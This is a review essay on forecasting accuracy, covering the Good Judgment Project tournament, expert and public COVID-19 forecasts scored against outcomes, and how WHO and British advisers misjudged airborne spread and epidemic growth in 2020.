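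*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years. At the start of each year, some forecasters took a training module of about 45 minutes. The probability version taught them to look for base rates, average several estimates and watch for errors such as overconfidence. The scenario version taught them to imagine more possible futures and question their assumptions. It was very similar to the training intelligence services already used, according to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), which covers four years of the tournament. Both versions improved accuracy in the first year, but probability training improved it more.

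The researchers also varied how people worked. Some forecast alone, some worked alone but saw the distribution of others' forecasts, and some joined teams that shared news and debated their reasoning. Those who saw the distribution were more accurate than those who worked entirely alone, and the teams were more accurate than both. Team members also had extra training in how to criticise and explain forecasts, which may account for part of their advantage.

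The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The tournament added up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, so scores run from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
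| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training took less than an hour and cut the scores of people working alone by about 8% or 9%, a modest improvement. Among teams, training helped only in the middle period. Joining a team cut an untrained forecaster's score by about 17% in the first two periods and by more than a third in the last week. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, which makes raw averages a little unreliable. But the effects of training and teamwork both held when the researchers compared people on the same questions, and when they allowed for how often and how late people forecast.

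The bottom row is a different kind of evidence because the researchers selected the superforecasters for their first-year scores and left no comparable group of top performers working alone or in ordinary teams. The results therefore can't show how much of the superforecasters' lead came from talent and how much from working together. Superforecasters also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answering 95 questions instead of 61.

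Superforecasters were better calibrated than even the trained teams, but much of their lead came from better discrimination. A forecaster can improve calibration by being less confident, but has to learn something about the case to discriminate better.

Calibration was worst at the extremes. When forecasters said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to people making confident forecasts early and not updating them.

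### What accurate forecasters had in common

If the scores were mostly luck, early success would be a poor predictor of later success. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, tested this on 743 people who had stayed for both years. They picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered about 15 of them on average. Over the remaining questions, the two groups' scores stayed more than half a standard deviation apart. That gap is large enough to sort a large pool of people, but not to be sure about any one of them.

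The study also correlated accuracy with the forecasters' traits and working conditions. A negative correlation means smaller errors.

| Factor | Correlation with error | How people came to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Working in a team | −0.30 | Random assignment |
| Probability training | −0.17 | Random assignment |
| Intelligence tests | −0.22 | Measured beforehand |
| Political knowledge | −0.22 | Measured beforehand |
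| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 | Measured beforehand |

Only the first two rows support a claim about causes. The correlations are also small. Teamwork accounts for 9% of the differences in accuracy between people and open-mindedness for 1%, based on the squares of their correlations. But the volunteers were already unusually clever and well informed, so intelligence and knowledge would probably have counted for more in a more varied group.

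Political knowledge correlated with accuracy as strongly as intelligence did, so these generalists did not succeed through method alone. One example in the paper is the question of whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by September 2011. A forecaster familiar with the UN would have known how easily Security Council members can delay a vote, but one who had only read the headlines might have thought recognition was imminent. Superforecasters who lack such knowledge have to find it quickly, and established experts are an obvious source.

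In the tournament, people's ratings of themselves as foxes or hedgehogs had no significant link with accuracy. This is weaker evidence against Tetlock's earlier result than it seems, because the tournament asked only one question about thinking style and people may not know which type they are. But it does mean that a government could not find good forecasters by asking applicants whether they are open to many ideas. The fuller test of open-mindedness did predict accuracy, though only slightly.

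Accurate forecasters also spent longer on a question before answering and revised their forecasts more often during the tournament. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that a model combining traits, conditions and behaviour had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, which accounts for about 41% of the differences in accuracy between people.

These results don't show that advisers should simply update more often, because nobody was assigned to do so, and people who return to a question every few days are probably more interested in it and better informed. Scores were also averaged over every day a question was open, which gave an advantage to anyone who kept up with the news. Updating helps only when the size of each change fits the evidence. In Massey and Wu's third experiment, students changed their predictions 42% more often than Bayes'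 rule would have, and were right 64% of the time instead of 69%.

### Do superforecasters beat experts?

The tournament mostly compared volunteers with other volunteers, so it doesn't settle whether the best of them beat specialists. In the best study that technicalities and colleagues found, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. In the others, the experts had aims besides accuracy, or there were too few of them to produce a good combined forecast.

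The figure people usually quote, a 30% advantage over intelligence analysts, comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column in which David Ignatius cited a participant in the project. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions in the later comparison had closed by then. The figure must therefore have come from other data, perhaps the previous year's results, but they do not know which.

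That later comparison mixed superforecasters with ordinary forecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler try to address this with results from the following year, when a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts. They infer that superforecasters should beat the analysts too. This inference is plausible but not strong, because the two results come from different years and different questions, and finding no significant difference between two methods does not show that they are equally good. Both authors also work for a company that sells superforecasters' predictions.

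The analysts may also not have been forecasting as experts. One commenter on the review noted that analysts tend to specialise, while the questions covered the whole world. A specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the rouble, and would have been an outsider on that question. The comparison may therefore be better evidence about the value of secret information, which apparently gave the analysts no great advantage, than about the value of expertise.

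On this evidence, superforecasters have not been shown to beat domain experts in general, and any advantage they have on short-range questions is probably small. Both groups have since answered the same questions, some of them about AI, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Treating the two groups as rivals may also be the wrong approach, because the algorithm that beat the analysts gave extra weight to forecasters with more expertise as well as to those with better records. Technicalities and colleagues are 33% confident that an expert with basic training who forecasts regularly would match the best forecasters.

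### How far the results reach

Tournament questions stayed open for three to four months on average, and none for much more than a year. Tetlock's experts, who did much worse against simple benchmarks, sometimes had to forecast five years ahead. Some of the improvement between the two projects may come from easier questions rather than better forecasters. Skill at forecasting politics over 100 days could fade to almost nothing over five years.

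The questions also had to have clear answers. One was whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, which the organisers defined as at least 20 people infected and five casualties. IARPA had already decided that H5N1 in China was worth asking about. In January 2020, much of the difficulty was working out what to ask, such as whether people without symptoms could spread the new coronavirus. Specialists may be much better than generalists at spotting such questions, but a tournament that supplies the questions doesn't measure that skill.

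Forecasters who rely on base rates can score badly when a sudden event occurs. One tournament question in September 2011 was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without such a clash. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. The trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Steady forecasts of 15% and 19% would have received roughly those scores.

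One surprise does not discredit forecasting from the base rate. If such clashes happen in one period out of five, someone who always says 20% will average a score of 0.32, better than the 0.5 that someone who knows nothing would get by always saying 50%. But if tensions rise and the true rate becomes 60%, the forecaster who stays at 20% will average 0.80. Staying at 20% is worse than always saying 50% once the true rate passes 35%.

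Good forecasters would eventually notice that the old rate no longer applied, and the tournament helped them by sending new scores whenever a question closed. In the first weeks of a pandemic or a bank run, almost no questions have closed, so forecasters have few scores to learn from. A strong tournament record is good evidence that someone will forecast ordinary questions well, but much weaker evidence that they will notice such a change quickly.

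## Surveys of experts and the public during COVID-19, scored against outcomes

Forecasting tournaments rarely cover the start of a crisis. But in spring 2020, several research groups asked experts and members of the public to forecast the course of COVID-19 or its effects on society, and later compared their answers with what happened.

### Experts and the public in April 2020

The most direct comparison comes from Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* They surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians, 19 epidemiologists and one virologist, with some counted in more than one role. Everyone answered four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year.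 For each, they gave a best guess and then a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The table shows the median guesses.

| Question | Outcome | Experts | Highly numerate public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
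| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Experts' forecasts were more accurate than the public's on all four questions, and more accurate than those of the quarter of the public who did best on a numeracy test. Even so, their median forecast of UK deaths was 40% of the real figure. They also underestimated infections and the UK fatality rate, but their forecast of the worldwide fatality rate was more than twice the later estimate. They gave almost the same fatality rate for Britain and the world, although Britain's older population made the disease far deadlier there.

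*Chimeric forecasting*, a later study of pandemic forecasts, points out that only the number of deaths has a directly observed answer. Recchia and colleagues based the other three answers on fatality rates that Imperial College London estimated in October 2020. Those rates could be somewhat wrong, but the public's guesses were so far off that a moderate error would not change the ranking.

The experts' ranges were too narrow. On average they contained 1.8 of the four correct answers, when well-calibrated ranges would have contained three. The ranges of highly numerate laypeople contained 0.7, and those of the whole public 0.5. The survey may have made everyone look more overconfident than they were, because it asked for a best guess first, which tends to pull the range towards that guess.

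The experts' lead was smallest on deaths, where the typical expert was off by a factor of 2.5 and the typical highly numerate layperson by a factor of 3.3. That difference falls just short of statistical significance. On infections, the factors were 3.2 for experts and 8.0 for numerate laypeople, and on the worldwide fatality rate they were 2.0 and 5.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on fatality rates simply because they had seen early estimates.

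The public's median guess was about 25 times too low for UK infections and more than three times too high for the UK fatality rate. These errors partly cancel in an estimate of deaths, because deaths equal infections times the fatality rate. Someone who knew little about the disease could therefore come fairly close to the experts on the number of deaths.

Recchia and colleagues recruited a convenience sample of experts through social media. Nearly half were statisticians, who may not have known much about epidemics. The researchers argue that stricter selection would, if anything, have widened the gap, which seems likely for the fatality rates. But the experts who answered the survey may also have been following the pandemic unusually closely, and we can learn little from them about the small group of scientists who advised ministers.

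The public expected even fewer deaths than the experts did. This is some evidence against the theory that long experience of false alarms makes experts underestimate a new threat, because if that were the main cause, people without the experience should have guessed higher. Forecasters also don't always err on the low side. Experts and models mostly predicted too many deaths in the 2014 Ebola outbreak, according to a review cited by Recchia and colleagues.

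Doctors and nurses had a smaller advantage. Cheese and Coulton (2021), in *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 823 British adults between 18 and 20 March 2020, days before the first national lockdown. About 47% of the 99 doctors and nurses expected more than 10,000 deaths in total, compared with 38% of the others. The median answer in both groups was between 1,000 and 10,000, even though Imperial College had just published an estimate of about 250,000 deaths with some control measures. The health workers did better on how long the disruption would last, with 40% expecting it to affect daily life for more than six months, compared with 20% of the others. The survey spread through WhatsApp and email, so neither group was representative.

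### Disease modellers from week to week

Repeated surveys can show whether experts improve as a crisis develops. For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) ran 13 weekly surveys of infectious-disease modellers from February to May 2020. Forty-one modellers took part, about 19 in a typical week. Every Monday and Tuesday, they forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by the end of the week. McAndrew and Reich then averaged the modellers' probabilities with equal weight.

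In the first four surveys, the pooled forecast was on average 51% too low. In the other nine, the average error was only 2.5%, probably because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In the fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March, the pooled 80% range for 22 March had an upper limit of about 24,000 cases, according to Recchia and colleagues. The count was about 33,000, so the central forecast must have been more than a quarter too low. The count for 29 March was higher than 15 of the 18 modellers who answered had thought possible.

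McAndrew and Reich note that accuracy improved after 9 March, when they began sending the modellers weekly feedback. The feedback may have helped, but there was no comparison group without it, and the task also became easier in April as growth in cases slowed.

In predicting case counts, the typical modeller scored worse than what McAndrew and Reich call an "unskilled forecaster" in each of the first five surveys, but better in seven of the last eight. This imaginary forecaster spread its probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers that any modeller had given. Its forecasts therefore used the experts' knowledge but were less certain than most of theirs. A modeller whose range ended below the real count had given that count zero probability.

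Pooling the forecasts protected against this kind of failure. The pooled 90% ranges contained the true number of cases in all 13 weeks. McAndrew and Reich think the ranges may have been too wide, but well-calibrated ranges would contain the true number in all 13 weeks about a quarter of the time. Across 44 questions of all kinds, the pooled forecast was in the better half 36 times, although it was rarely the best.

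The modellers' forecasts for the whole year were arguably more valuable than their weekly ones. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19, their pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of 2020, and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The final count was about 337,000. The central forecast was too low in all five surveys that asked the question, ranging from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, but it was always closer than that of a computational model used by the federal government, which in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. A government that had prepared for the modellers' 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths would have been much less surprised by the outcome.

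In early May, generalists on the forecasting website Metaculus answered the same question about deaths in 2020. Their median was 197,000, against 256,000 for the modellers, according to Recchia and colleagues. The modellers' median was closer to the outcome. Both groups' ranges contained the outcome, but the Metaculus range of 120,000 to 460,000 was much narrower than the modellers' 80% range of 118,000 to 1.2 million. A score that rewards precision could favour either group, and one question is not enough to determine which was better.

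McAndrew and Reich also tried conditional forecasts, which help when a warning might change people's behaviour. They asked how many daily cases Georgia, Texas and Washington state would have several weeks later if each state loosened restrictions and if it did not. For the scenario closer to what each state did, the pooled forecast was off by 18%, 23% and 5%. For the other scenario, it was off by 54% to 76%. These are good results, but the scenarios matched events only loosely. Washington reopened 25 of its 39 counties, which falls between the two.

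### Human judgment against computer models

By autumn 2020 there was enough data for many research groups to run forecasting models every week. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues tested whether people could still add anything to these forecasts in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022). Between October 2020 and March 2021, volunteers looked at charts of recent data and drew forecasts for the next four weeks. Bosse and colleagues averaged these and compared the result with an ensemble forecast, which combined about five models from other teams.

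For forecasts two weeks ahead, the human forecast's error was 11% smaller than the ensemble's on cases but 26% larger on deaths. The error score penalises ranges for being too wide and for missing the true value.

The likely reason is that forecasting cases and forecasting deaths require different abilities. Case numbers can change direction suddenly when a government acts or people change their behaviour, and human forecasters can learn of these changes from the news. Nobody predicted the November peak in Germany, but the human forecasts adjusted to the new trend fastest, possibly because the volunteers knew about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November. Deaths follow cases after a delay and in a fairly regular proportion, which a model can calculate better than a person can estimate by eye.

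The human forecasters were overconfident about case numbers. Their 90% ranges contained the true number 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. They still beat the models on cases because their central forecasts were good.

This study tested a small group with considerable expertise rather than the general public. Of the 32 participants, 17 called themselves experts in forecasting or epidemiology. Only about six people forecast in a typical week, and the only two who took part every week were among the study's authors. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reports that the results held when only the self-declared experts were counted. Other studies also found that pooled human forecasts could compete with models. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues,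 2022) reports that pooled forecasts often did better than models, although some of its authors worked for Metaculus or Good Judgment, which produce such forecasts.

A follow-up in Britain, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023), compared experts with other volunteers more directly. Ninety people made forecasts between May and August 2021, and 21 of them said they had professional experience in infectious-disease modelling or a related field. The researchers built one combined forecast from the experts, one from the non-experts and one from all participants. The table gives the expert and non-expert errors two weeks ahead, relative to the error of the all-participant forecast, so a figure above 1 means the group did worse than all participants combined.

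| Forecast | How the error is measured | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | In numbers of people | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Cases | In proportion to the total | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Deaths | In numbers of people | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Deaths | In proportion to the total | 1.29 | 1.06 |

Experts forecast cases slightly better than non-experts did. For deaths, which group did better depends on whether errors are measured in numbers of people, which gives most weight to the weeks with the highest totals, or proportionally, which treats a forecast of half the true number as equally bad in any week. Experts were also better calibrated on cases, though the study covered only 13 weeks. Their 90% ranges contained the true number in ten of those weeks (77%), compared with seven (54%) for non-experts.

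The earlier split between cases and deaths did not clearly recur. People's direct forecasts of the numbers were 11% better than the ensemble on deaths and 3% worse on cases, measured in numbers of people. Vaccination and a new variant were changing the proportion of cases that ended in death, and Bosse and colleagues suggest that some models may have adapted more slowly than people did. The models' advantage on deaths in Germany and Poland may therefore depend on a stable relationship between cases and deaths.

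### Social scientists on the effects of the pandemic

In spring 2020, psychologists often told reporters how the pandemic would change society. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues examined 719 such statements in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (2023). More than a quarter were outside the speaker's area of expertise, and almost half came with no justification.

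In one study, 717 scientists from many countries, about 80% of them psychologists, and 394 members of the American public predicted how US society would change. Researchers could check ten of the predictions after six months. The scientists got the direction of change right 50.5% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the public's.

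The scientists behind that average agreed with one another a great deal. 89% correctly predicted more depression, but only 17% were right about loneliness and 13% about life satisfaction, because most expected both to get worse and neither did. Because so many made the same mistakes, the average depends heavily on which ten topics the researchers could check. A different ten might have produced a noticeably better or worse score.

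Unpredictable events do not fully explain the failure. In autumn 2020, another 270 scientists estimated how the same things had changed over the previous six months, and were right 51.9% of the time. They usually had no published data to go on, but they had lived through the period. Yet in a separate survey, Americans ranked psychologists among the groups most likely to predict the pandemic's social effects accurately.

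The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, gave social scientists more time and better information. Teams received more than three years of monthly data on 12 measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams, some of them returning, forecast the following six months.

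On average, the scientists still did no better than simple statistical methods or 802 members of the public. The simple methods were the historical average, a straight trend line and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds random changes that vary as much as past ones did. The scientists clearly beat all three methods on one of 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. They beat the public, who took part only in the first tournament, on four measures and roughly tied with them on the other eight.

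In the first tournament, many teams forecast values close to the last figures from before the pandemic. Several measures then jumped and later drifted back, so the forecasts were worse for the first six months than for the last six. Forecasters who rely on the recent past are likely to make this mistake after a structural break, and the public made much the same one.

Some teams did better than others. Accuracy was higher for:

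- teams with members who had published research on the topic
- teams with experience of earlier forecasting tournaments
- teams that used past data, and simple models rather than complex ones
- teams that brought together several disciplines.

In the first tournament, the scientists' forecasts were significantly better than the public's when they used past data, but not when they relied on theory or intuition alone, as 42% did. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy, and explicitly considering the course of the pandemic did not significantly improve the forecasts.

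Expertise improved accuracy only slightly. Publications on the topic accounted for about 0.7% of the differences in accuracy and tournament experience for about 1%, so neither would help a minister much in choosing between two teams.

Teams that returned in November had seen how their first forecasts turned out. Their new forecasts were much better than their old ones, but no better than those of first-time teams, so new data explains the improvement at least as well as learning from mistakes does. This is one reason to doubt that feedback was what improved the disease modellers' forecasts in March 2020.

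### Does distance from the question explain the results?

One explanation for these results is that expertise helps less the further a question is from the expert's own field. People who work with diseases or statistics clearly beat the public on infections and fatality rates. Doctors and nurses, who treat infections but rarely model epidemics, did only a little better than other adults. Psychologists, who mostly study individuals and small groups, had no overall lead when asked about a whole country. This would also explain why teams that had published on the topic did better.

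Comparing these studies is risky, however, because they differed in much more than distance. Published estimates already existed for some of the epidemic questions, while nobody in April 2020 could look up how lonely Americans would be in October. The social scientists were also compared with simple statistical methods. Recchia and colleagues' survey didn't include that comparison, so a trend line might have beaten its experts too.

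Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons across studies, and they give mixed evidence on whether expertise improves accuracy. Hutcherson and colleagues found that scientists were no more accurate on topics where they reported having expertise. Professors did no better than graduate students, and in a few areas did worse. The Forecasting Collaborative did find an advantage from expertise, which it measured by counting publications, probably a better measure than self-report. But the advantage was so small that a study scoring only the direction of change could easily miss it.

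Hutcherson and colleagues suggest that expertise about individuals may not prepare psychologists to judge whole societies. If so, predicting changes in national depression rates falls well outside even a depression specialist's expertise. This may well be right, but whenever experts fail, someone can defend the explanation by saying that the question was outside their field. A proper test would have to measure, before anyone knew the results, how close each question was to the experts' field.

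Much of an expert's advantage early in a crisis may come from knowing which figures exist and which to trust, so outsiders could catch up quickly once somebody publishes the figures clearly. Among the British volunteers in 2021, experts and non-experts saw the same charts of cases, deaths, tests and vaccinations, and the experts' lead was slight. In April 2020 the public had no such charts in front of them, and the gap on infections and fatality rates was large. The comparison is rough, because the non-experts of 2021 were keen volunteers and not a cross-section of the public.

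Expertise helps less without good data. In early March 2020, disease modellers greatly overestimated the share of American infections that testing had found. Their estimates of total infections were between 100 and 1,000 times smaller than most estimates researchers made a year later. Computational models at the time made the same error. This was a technical question central to the modellers' own field, so working outside their expertise cannot explain the error. With so little testing, they had almost no data that could have corrected their estimates.

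Accuracy may come from practice at forecasting rather than from subject expertise. In the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments, practice mattered at least as much as having published on the topic. Recchia and colleagues mention that a group of practised forecasters on Metaculus appear to have outperformed infectious-disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions, and they decline to conclude that experts without forecasting training would beat such a group. Their survey is good evidence for trusting an epidemiologist over a layperson, but a government choosing between an epidemiologist and a practised generalist forecaster would need a different comparison.

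## Case histories from COVID-19: airborne spread and advice to the British government

The surveys measured how wrong experts were in 2020, but mostly could not show how they came to be wrong. Minutes, letters and inquiry evidence sometimes show this, and these records are unusually full for WHO's denial that the virus spread through the air and for the advice British ministers received before the first lockdown.

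### The dispute over airborne spread

In March 2020, a choir in Skagit Valley, Washington, rehearsed indoors without masks. The Colorado Sun reports that 87% of those present caught COVID-19 or probably did, and that two died. Public health agencies then believed that the virus spread mainly via surfaces and large droplets that fall to the ground close to the infected person. On 28 March, WHO announced on Twitter that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It made an exception only for certain medical procedures that produce a fine spray.

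Jose-Luis Jimenez, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Colorado who studied smoke and pollution, read about the choir and concluded that the agencies were wrong. In early April, he and other aerosol researchers met WHO officials, described outbreaks in the choir, in restaurants and on cruise ships, and explained how long particles of different sizes stay in the air. Jimenez told the newspaper that the officials were condescending and took none of it seriously, though that is one participant's account.

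On 6 July, 239 scientists from 32 countries published an open letter to WHO and other bodies. They wrote that the evidence for indoor spread through tiny aerosols was "beyond any reasonable doubt", according to Heidt's *Scientists Urge Consideration of Airborne SARS-CoV-2 Transmission*.

*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) describes how slowly the agencies changed their position. WHO first conceded that airborne spread was possible but unlikely. In November 2020 it began to promote ventilation, which helps only against an airborne virus, without explaining the change. It accepted that aerosols were important on 30 April 2021, and finally used the word "airborne" on one of its web pages in December 2021. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted a statement accepting airborne spread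 in September 2020, withdrew it three days later, and acknowledged the importance of aerosols on 7 May 2021.

The aerosol scientists judged a technical question correctly about a year before WHO agreed with them. Part of WHO's mistake was overconfidence. If it had said in March 2020 that the main route of transmission was uncertain, it would have had much less to retract.

### What the physics says

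A small droplet in still air soon reaches a steady falling speed, which depends on the square of its diameter:

fall speed = (droplet density × gravity × diameter²) ÷ (18 × viscosity of air)

A droplet twenty times as wide therefore falls about 400 times as fast. The table gives rough times for a water droplet to fall 1.5 metres, about the height of an adult's mouth. A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre.

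| Diameter | Fall speed | Time to fall 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 5 microns | 0.08 cm per second | 33 minutes |
| 20 microns | 1.2 cm per second | 2 minutes |
| 50 microns | 7.5 cm per second | 20 seconds |
| 100 microns | 25 to 30 cm per second | 5 or 6 seconds |

Infection-control guidance usually treated particles larger than 5 microns as droplets that land within a metre or two, and smaller ones as aerosols that float. But the physics doesn't change abruptly at 5 microns. A 20-micron droplet stays airborne for two minutes, and a draught of 10 centimetres per second could carry it 12 metres in that time. Droplets also shrink as they evaporate, which keeps them airborne longer. Aerosol scientists put the boundary at roughly 100 microns, above which droplets fall within seconds and people rarely inhale them.

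The distinction between the two kinds of droplet goes back to experiments in the 1930s by William Wells, a sanitary scientist at Harvard, who put the boundary near 100 microns. Katherine Randall, Linsey Marr and others, who also worked on the 2022 history, traced the 5-micron figure to research on tuberculosis. Particles have to be about that small to get deep into the lung, where tuberculosis takes hold. At some point, people seem to have started using this figure to judge how far particles travel through a room.

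Aerosols, like cigarette smoke, are most concentrated near the person breathing them out, so airborne spread would mostly infect people nearby, as droplet spread would. Both sides accepted that most people caught the virus at close range. Infection-control specialists took this as a sign of droplets, but it doesn't favour either theory. Outbreaks in which one person infected people across a room were much better evidence of airborne spread, because large droplets could hardly explain them.

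### Why the specialists resisted

Jimenez and colleagues explain the resistance through history. For most of the past two thousand years, people blamed disease on bad air, or miasma. Germ theory overturned this in the nineteenth century, when scientists found that diseases such as cholera and malaria spread in other ways. In 1910, Charles Chapin, a prominent American public health official, was trying to get people to take contact and droplet infection seriously, and he declared airborne spread most unlikely. His view became standard, and for the next fifty years specialists thought airborne spread was unimportant for every major respiratory disease, until a 1962 demonstration that tuberculosis was airborne. Even then, they widely accepted it only for the few diseases that clearly infected people who had not been in the same room as a patient.

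On this account, infection-control specialists' field had given them a strong prior belief against airborne spread, based on a misreading of old evidence. More years in the field would only have strengthened that belief. Jimenez and colleagues add that people who run institutions can become defensive when outsiders challenge them. They also mention more ordinary explanations, such as the cost of ventilation and respirators (tight-fitting masks that filter the air).

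Several of these authors had taken part in the dispute, and Jimenez had led much of the campaign. They looked for studies that contradicted their account, but searched systematically only in English and did not compare this case with others in which health agencies changed their minds quickly. Their dates for WHO's and the CDC's changes of position are easy to check, but their explanation of why the changes took so long is more open to question.

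Those who doubted that the virus was airborne had reasons too. In July 2020, the infection specialists Michael Klompas, Meghan Baker and Chanu Rhee pointed out in the medical journal *JAMA* that an infected person passed the virus to about 2.5 others on average, far fewer than with measles, which everyone agreed was airborne. Only about 5% of close contacts caught it. These were sensible grounds for doubting that the virus spread just like measles, but weaker grounds for doubting that it was airborne at all, since tuberculosis is airborne and much less contagious than measles.

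Respirators were also scarce in early 2020. Telling hospitals that the virus was airborne would have implied that all staff near patients needed respirators, which many hospitals could not buy. The shortage made it harder to give advice, but it was not evidence about how the virus spread. WHO could have said that the virus might be airborne and that, while supplies were short, respirators should go first to the staff at highest risk.

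The case for airborne spread came from both medical experts and outsiders. Physicians, a microbiologist and an epidemiologist wrote the 2022 history with chemists and engineers. Jimenez told The Colorado Sun that health scientists who had questioned the droplet theory "had been ridiculed and ignored for decades", and that he could push harder because he was an outsider. This fits the theory of reputational herding, since a chemist's career does not depend on what infection-control specialists think of him. The outsiders contributed knowledge of particles and could speak more bluntly, but part of the medical case already existed.

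### What British advisers believed in February and March 2020

Scientific advice reached British ministers mainly through SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, whose membership changes with each emergency. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, convened it on 22 January 2020 and chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. Specialist groups advised SAGE, including SPI-M-O on modelling and SPI-B on behaviour.

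The advisers did not think Britain could stop the virus, so the aim was to make the first peak lower and later. According to minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), Vallance told ministers that completely suppressing the disease was impossible and would probably cause a larger second peak later in the year, when hospitals might be under more strain.

Planning for influenza shaped this view. A SAGE paper of 3 March, *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (2020), compared the new disease with the assumptions in Britain's existing plans. In its worst case, with no countermeasures, half of all cases would occur within three weeks. The planners also expected no vaccine in time for a British epidemic. If everyone will eventually be exposed to the virus without a vaccine, suppression only postpones infections. But Britain began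 vaccinating in December 2020, so postponing infections would have saved many more lives than the planners assumed. They rightly expected a severe second wave in winter, when deaths peaked on 19 January 2021.

SAGE also misjudged the timing. On 5 March, it supported introducing home isolation for people with symptoms within one or two weeks (*SAGE 13 minutes*, 2020). It thought that stopping all social contact in public places, including restaurants and bars, would work but "would be very difficult to implement". On 10 March, it put Britain four to five weeks behind Italy (*SAGE 14 minutes*, 2020). On 13 March, it realised that its data were five to seven days old and that there were more cases than it had thought. It still expected "broadly the same epidemic trajectory and time to peak" (*SAGE 15 minutes*, 2020). On 16 March, it changed its advice and called for more social distancing as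 soon as possible (*Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus*, 2020).

The most damaging error was probably underestimating the growth rate. As late as 18 March, SAGE thought it reasonable to assume that cases doubled every five to seven days. By 23 March, it estimated that the number of intensive-care patients was doubling every three to four days. Over two weeks, an epidemic that doubles every six days grows fivefold, while one that doubles every three and a half days grows sixteenfold. The lag in the data made the error worse, because at the faster rate week-old figures include only a quarter of current cases.

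Anyone could have seen a warning in Italy's published figures. Reported deaths there rose from 107 on 4 March to 1,266 on 13 March, doubling about every two and a half days. Early counts can overstate growth as hospitals get better at identifying cases, but such a large gap between the reported and assumed growth rates should have raised doubts about the assumption. In this case, simply extrapolating the trend would have been more accurate than the experts' figure.

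The third belief was that people might tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early. Whitty said this at a press conference on 12 March, and the idea became known as behavioural fatigue. Robert West, a psychologist on SPI-B, later said that the term "certainly didn't come from SPI-B" and was not one that behavioural science used, according to The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'*. Hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter questioning the evidence for it. Whitty, a physician, was in effect answering a question from another field while specialists in that field were available. Most people kept to the rules for months, although later international surveys found that physical distancing slowly declined.

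The idea that the public would tire of restrictions may have influenced the timing of the lockdown less than its critics suggest. Pagel, in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*, accepts that the idea was mistaken but points out that SAGE recommended a lockdown no more than about a week before it began. Ministers were therefore not delaying a lockdown that their scientists were demanding.

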